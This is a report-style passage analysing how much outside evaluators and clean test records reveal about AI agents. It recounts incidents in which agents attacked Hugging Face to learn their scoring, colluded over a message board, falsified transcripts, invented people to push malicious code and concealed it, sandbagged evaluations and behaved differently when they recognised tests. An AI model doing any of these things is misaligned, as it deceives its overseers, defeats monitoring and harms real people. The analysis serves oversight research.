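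Before these arrangements began, the companies had given outsiders more limited access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in May 2026. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public version in line with its review. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

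The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how inadequate such access can be. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three researchers had six days on site. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than their own.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work on those terms and would publish its results. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic cannot block publication. It can request cuts only in narrow categories, such as customer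 data, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the cuts are justified. At the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, however, evaluators need the company's permission to publish.

OpenAI announced its own programme in November, with four assessors and narrower terms.

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes its terms. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report a refusal to confirm.
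- METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, where a model learns from rewards. It will also assess OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests of model behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will examine the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

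Assessors notice fewer breaches if each examines a different part of the company's work. If three assessors independently examined all of it, and each had a 30% chance of noticing any given breach, together they would notice about 66% of breaches. If they divided the work between them, they would notice only 30%.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but said it did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI calls the programme a first phase, so it could still keep the pledge later.

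An opportunist under pressure would also invite some assessors in, so the invitation alone is weak evidence. The right to publish unwelcome findings is better evidence, because a company with something to hide has more to lose by granting it. But the value of this right depends on what assessors hear. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two of them believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, x will fall if other employees become afraid to talk.

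Assessors also have their own reputations and incentives. An assessor that needs a developer's money or future access may hesitate to criticise it. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that nobody had yet settled who would pay for the evaluators' work.

### What the law can add

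A legal penalty can deter a company that cares little about its future reputation. If a company that is caught must also pay F straight away, breaking a promise pays only when

G > x(F + δL / (1 − δ)).

With x = 0.5 and δ = 0.6, a penalty of 7.5L would raise the limit from 0.75L to 4.5L, the same as for the patient company without a penalty.

California's lawsuit could have a similar effect. It alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive and asks the court to make the company give up any profits from the practices at issue (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Such an order would remove some or all of G. OpenAI says it takes the problem seriously and has been open about it.

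Some safety frameworks that began as voluntary policies now have a basis in state law, through California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. In September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that includes outside evaluation. Australia plans AI safety legislation in 2027 and is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

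A reporting deadline would make a delay like OpenAI's an offence in itself. It might also reduce the stigma of reporting, since people can infer less about a company from an incident report when every company has to file them. But a duty to report only known incidents would reward companies that do not look for them, so the law would also have to require companies to look for incidents.

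## What an AI agent's clean record does and does not show

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Each attempt at a task is called a run. A developer that searches its logs for incidents will find that most of what its agents did was harmless. Testers can collect thousands of runs without an incident in a day, a far longer record than any motorist has of a mechanic. How much we can infer from those runs about the next one depends on why the agent might misbehave.

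### Agents that fail at random

Suppose an agent misbehaves at random, with the same small probability f in every run. The chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − f)ⁿ, which is about 5% when f is 3/n. So after n clean runs, we can say with 95% confidence that f is below about 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 runs.

An upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate may be too high for an agent that many people use, because an agent that failed that often would misbehave 3,000 times in a million runs. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million clean runs.

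The formula also assumes that reviewers notice every bad run. If they notice only half, the limit after 1,000 apparently clean runs is 0.6%. If an agent always acts the same way on a given task, running 20 tasks 50 times each provides no more evidence than running each task once, and the agent might still fail on up to 14% of such tasks.

### Agents that behave well because it is a test

Now suppose testers think there is a 5% chance that the agent is an opportunist, which misbehaves when it expects to get away with it, and a 95% chance that it always behaves well. The table shows the probability, after a series of clean tests, that the agent is an opportunist.

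| How often an opportunist would misbehave in tests | After 100 clean tests | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9% | 0.0002% | almost 0% |
| 0.1% | 4.5% | 1.9% | 0.0002% |
| 0.01% | 4.95% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| Never | 5% | 5% | 5% |

If an agent has a 5% chance of being an opportunist before testing, and an opportunist would misbehave in 1% of tests, then 1,000 clean tests lower that chance to about 1 in 440,000. But if an opportunist would behave well in every test, the chance stays at 5%. This is another case of pooling, since both types of agent produce the same record. Such an opportunist is like the enemy in Sobel's model, who tells the truth until the stakes are high enough.

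Testers don't know which row of the table applies. Suppose they divide the 5% into a 4% chance of a careless opportunist, which would misbehave in 1% of tests, and a 1% chance of a careful one, which never would. After 1,000 clean tests, they can almost rule out the careless one, but the chance of the careful one is still about 1%, and more clean tests would not reduce it.

If the next run is one in which a careful opportunist would certainly misbehave, the risk is therefore about 1%. Treating the same record as evidence about random failures would give a risk of 0.3% or less.

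### Whether models can tell a test from real work

An agent can behave better in tests than in ordinary use only if the two differ in some way it can detect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for signs of such a difference in six open-weight models, whose internal workings anyone can examine, by training a simple classifier on each model's internal activity. Given one test prompt and one prompt from ordinary use, the classifier could tell which was which more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal activity therefore differs between tests and ordinary use, but this result alone does not show that the difference affects their behavior.

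A model that is bad at recognising tests would find it hard to misbehave often without being caught. Suppose how real a run looks to the model follows one bell curve for tests and another of equal width for real work. Suppose also that the model misbehaves only when a run looks real enough to pass a threshold, set to give it a 95% chance of getting through 1,000 tests unnoticed. At 70% accuracy in recognising tests, it could misbehave in only about one real run in 1,200, compared with 6% of real runs at 95% accuracy and 28% at 99%. Clean tests are therefore useful evidence about a model that is bad at spotting them, though the rare run in which it misbehaves might be an important one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* notes that the ability to recognise tests appears to increase with model size.

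Some models have openly shown awareness of being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a finding by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise tests of its alignment and often understood their exact purpose. OpenAI says that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests.

A related problem arises when a model learns to please its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recalls a well-known case in which a system playing a computer game earned rewards for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the system learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Its record would have been perfect for as long as the coin stayed there.

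Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a summary of the same study, explains why this is hard to detect in language models. A model that pursues the grader's approval and one that pursues the intended goal behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore trained models on artificial documents to change their beliefs about what the grader rewards. If a model's behaviour changes with those beliefs, it was probably pursuing the grader's approval. Running more of the ordinary tests could not distinguish the two kinds of model, just as ten early price wars could not distinguish a weak monopolist from a strong one.

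### Ten bad runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what new models can do before their public release. In July 2026, it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

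Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35, or 3%. The other five models had 44 runs in total, all clean. Even if all five had the same failure rate, 44 clean runs would only show that the rate was probably below about 7%.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

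These rates do not carry over to ordinary use. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules. But AISI found that this did not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents broke the rules even when they had the instructions they needed. The runs were also not independent, since most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

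AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it thought it was in a fictional scenario. If it thought the whole internet was part of the exercise, its conduct is weaker evidence of how it would treat people it knew to be real. If it knew that the people were real and that AISI was testing it, being tested did not restrain it, so it was not a careful opportunist.

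The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring first raised an alarm on 28 July. Anyone who counted clean runs on 27 July would have included some in which the behaviour had occurred.

### What earlier tests would have missed at Hugging Face

In the same month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these later joined the attack.

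Perhaps 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break into in the way the task required. Agents given an impossible task often looked for another way to get a passing score, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The same agents might have completed thousands of solvable tasks without misbehaving. Such failures depend on the kind of task and need not depend on whether anyone is watching. If none of an agent's 1,000 clean runs included an impossible task, those runs provide no upper limit on how often it would cheat when given one.

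The agents also influenced one another. Over 90% of the 533 agents using the message board before the attack soon joined the attack. If each had independently had a 1% chance of joining, about five would have done so. One agent noted that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it". Testing agents one at a time would not have revealed how each would respond to hundreds of others.

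Even the transcripts were not entirely reliable. The agents believed an automated scorer would read them to check for cheating, although OpenAI was not using such a check. At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some false entries. The false entries METR found were all small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler changes. Firms in Pei's model could only erase bad periods from their records, but these agents could put false entries in theirs.

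METR's figures do not give a general failure rate, because OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the message board. The figures also come mainly from one internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

### Whether an agent has a reputation to protect

A normal type protects its reputation only if it will benefit later from being trusted, and an agent whose run ends tonight may not benefit. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes an AI that wants a high reward in its current episode from one that wants to be deployed, regardless of its reward.

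An AI that cares only about the current episode behaves like a player with δ = 0. It has a reason to behave well when it expects a grader to reward this, but no reason to pass up a reward today to be trusted next month. Redwood Research thinks an idealised AI of this kind would probably be noticeable at first. An AI that wants to be deployed is more like Kreps and Wilson's weak monopolist. It could lose everything it wants by failing one test, so it would have a reason to pass every test.

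There is some evidence that current systems make such trade-offs. Apollo Research tested GPT-5 before its 2025 release, and *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that the model sometimes deliberately did badly in an evaluation to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. The model also broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools, though it deceived less often than the earlier model o3.

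The Hugging Face agents planned around what they thought a scorer would check. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could help only other agents. This matters for the theory because a short-lived agent that cares about others can have the incentives of a long-lived one, much as a retiring owner did when the firm's name could be sold.

Other evidence points against treating these systems as strategic players. Apollo found that goals stated in GPT-5's instructions strongly influenced how deceptive it was, so a long-term goal seen in a test may have come from the tester's instructions. The Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter argues that "values" may be a misleading metaphor for language models, because their behaviour depends so much on context.

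The Hugging Face agents were less careful than a player trying to protect its reputation with OpenAI would have been. METR found that their efforts to get past security checks were mostly short-sighted, and that the agents seldom reasoned about hiding from people. They discussed cheating openly in their written reasoning, even though a scorer with access to the full transcript could have read it. Many had no clear idea of how the attack would help them.

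There is therefore much stronger evidence that agents plan around a grader during a task than that they protect a reputation over months. But the calculation of how much clean tests show does not depend on whether the agent has a strategy. An agent that learned in training a habit of behaving well in anything that looks like a test would produce the same clean record as one that planned to deceive the testers.

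The distinction matters for developers because the threat of losing trust works only on a system that looks ahead and cares about being trusted. If the behavior is a habit, developers need tests that resemble real work more closely, or tests that change what the model believes about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues' do.

### Updates, prompts and copies

A long record is useful only if the agent that will do the next job is the same, in the relevant respects, as the one that produced the record. Suppose 1,000 clean tests have reduced the probability that an agent is an opportunist to almost zero, and its developer then updates the model. If there is a 10% chance that the update makes the old record irrelevant, and a new agent would have a 5% chance of being an opportunist, the probability rises to about 0.5%. More tests of the old version would not reduce that probability.

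New instructions may also change an agent's type, as Apollo's results for GPT-5 suggest. Keeping a separate record for each combination of model, instructions and tools would be safer, but each record would be short. If 1,000 clean runs are split equally among 50 combinations, each has only 20 runs, and its failure rate could be as high as 14%. If all the combinations behave alike, the runs can be pooled, and the upper limit on the failure rate falls to 0.3%. Testers therefore need some evidence that the combinations are similar before pooling the runs.

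Unlike the members of Tirole's groups, copies of a model with the same instructions and tools share a type, so one copy's clean run or failure is evidence about all of them. But a shared record may not give the copies a reason to behave well. A copy that cares only about its own run bears almost none of the loss when it damages the record, like one apple grower among thousands.

### When a new name costs nothing

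A reputation system for agents would also need to stop them from escaping a bad record by changing their names. Websites have this problem with human users, and the agent that invented several people to support its code showed that AI agents can create false identities too.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied a large population whose members meet at random and can take a new identity at any time, so someone who cheats can come back as a newcomer with no record. Considerable cooperation is still possible if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from players with an established good reputation.

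Suppose an honest job is worth 1 to an agent, cheating on it brings an extra 0.5, and the agent's discount factor δ is 0.9. If new names are free and clients treat newcomers as well as anyone else, an agent that cheats and changes its name loses nothing. To deter this, a newcomer's first job must pay at least 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, less. If clients discover only half of all cheating, it must pay at least 1.11 less, so an honest newcomer would lose money on its first job.

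These dues hardly matter to an agent that keeps one name for a hundred jobs, but an agent that takes a new name for every task would pay them each time. It would lose more than half its earnings even if clients discovered all cheating. Developers of honest agents would therefore have a reason to keep each agent's name the same across runs.

Friedman and Resnick proved that if players have finite lives, can change their identities and occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium can sustain significantly more cooperation than one in which newcomers accept poor treatment until they have built a good record. So when new names are easy to get, some cooperation is lost even if most newcomers are honest.

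In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, a seminar on the paper, Van Deursen covers two possible remedies. One is to charge for each identifier. In the example, a fee of 0.56 would deter cheating as effectively as the dues did, and a thousand false reviewers would cost 560. But a fee also keeps out honest newcomers who cannot afford it. The other remedy is for participants to commit themselves to an identifier. If they could not replace it, clients could treat newcomers well from the start.

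Ford and Strauss (2008) argue that online misconduct usually goes unpunished because identities are disposable, and that anonymity itself is not the problem. They propose "pseudonym parties", events that people attend in person so that each gets exactly one online persona. Others could hold that persona to account without knowing the person's real name.

An AI agent cannot attend a party, so a similar scheme would have to link it to a person or company responsible for it. If one company ran thousands of agents, the behavior of each would count toward the same record. The company would then have a reason to shut down agents that behaved badly, as Tirole's firm dismissed careless workers to protect its reputation.

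After one agent on the message board accidentally impersonated another, some agents tried to solve part of the identity problem by adding cryptographic signatures to their messages. METR found that at least 19 agents posted keys for checking signatures and sent 429 signed messages, although at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking it.

A valid signature shows that a message came from someone who holds a particular key. It does not show who runs the agent or prevent the agent from creating a second key under another name. An agent could also give its key to another agent. AISI's agents did something similar with their accounts, so anyone who judged such an account by its past activity would have been judging an agent that no longer controlled it.
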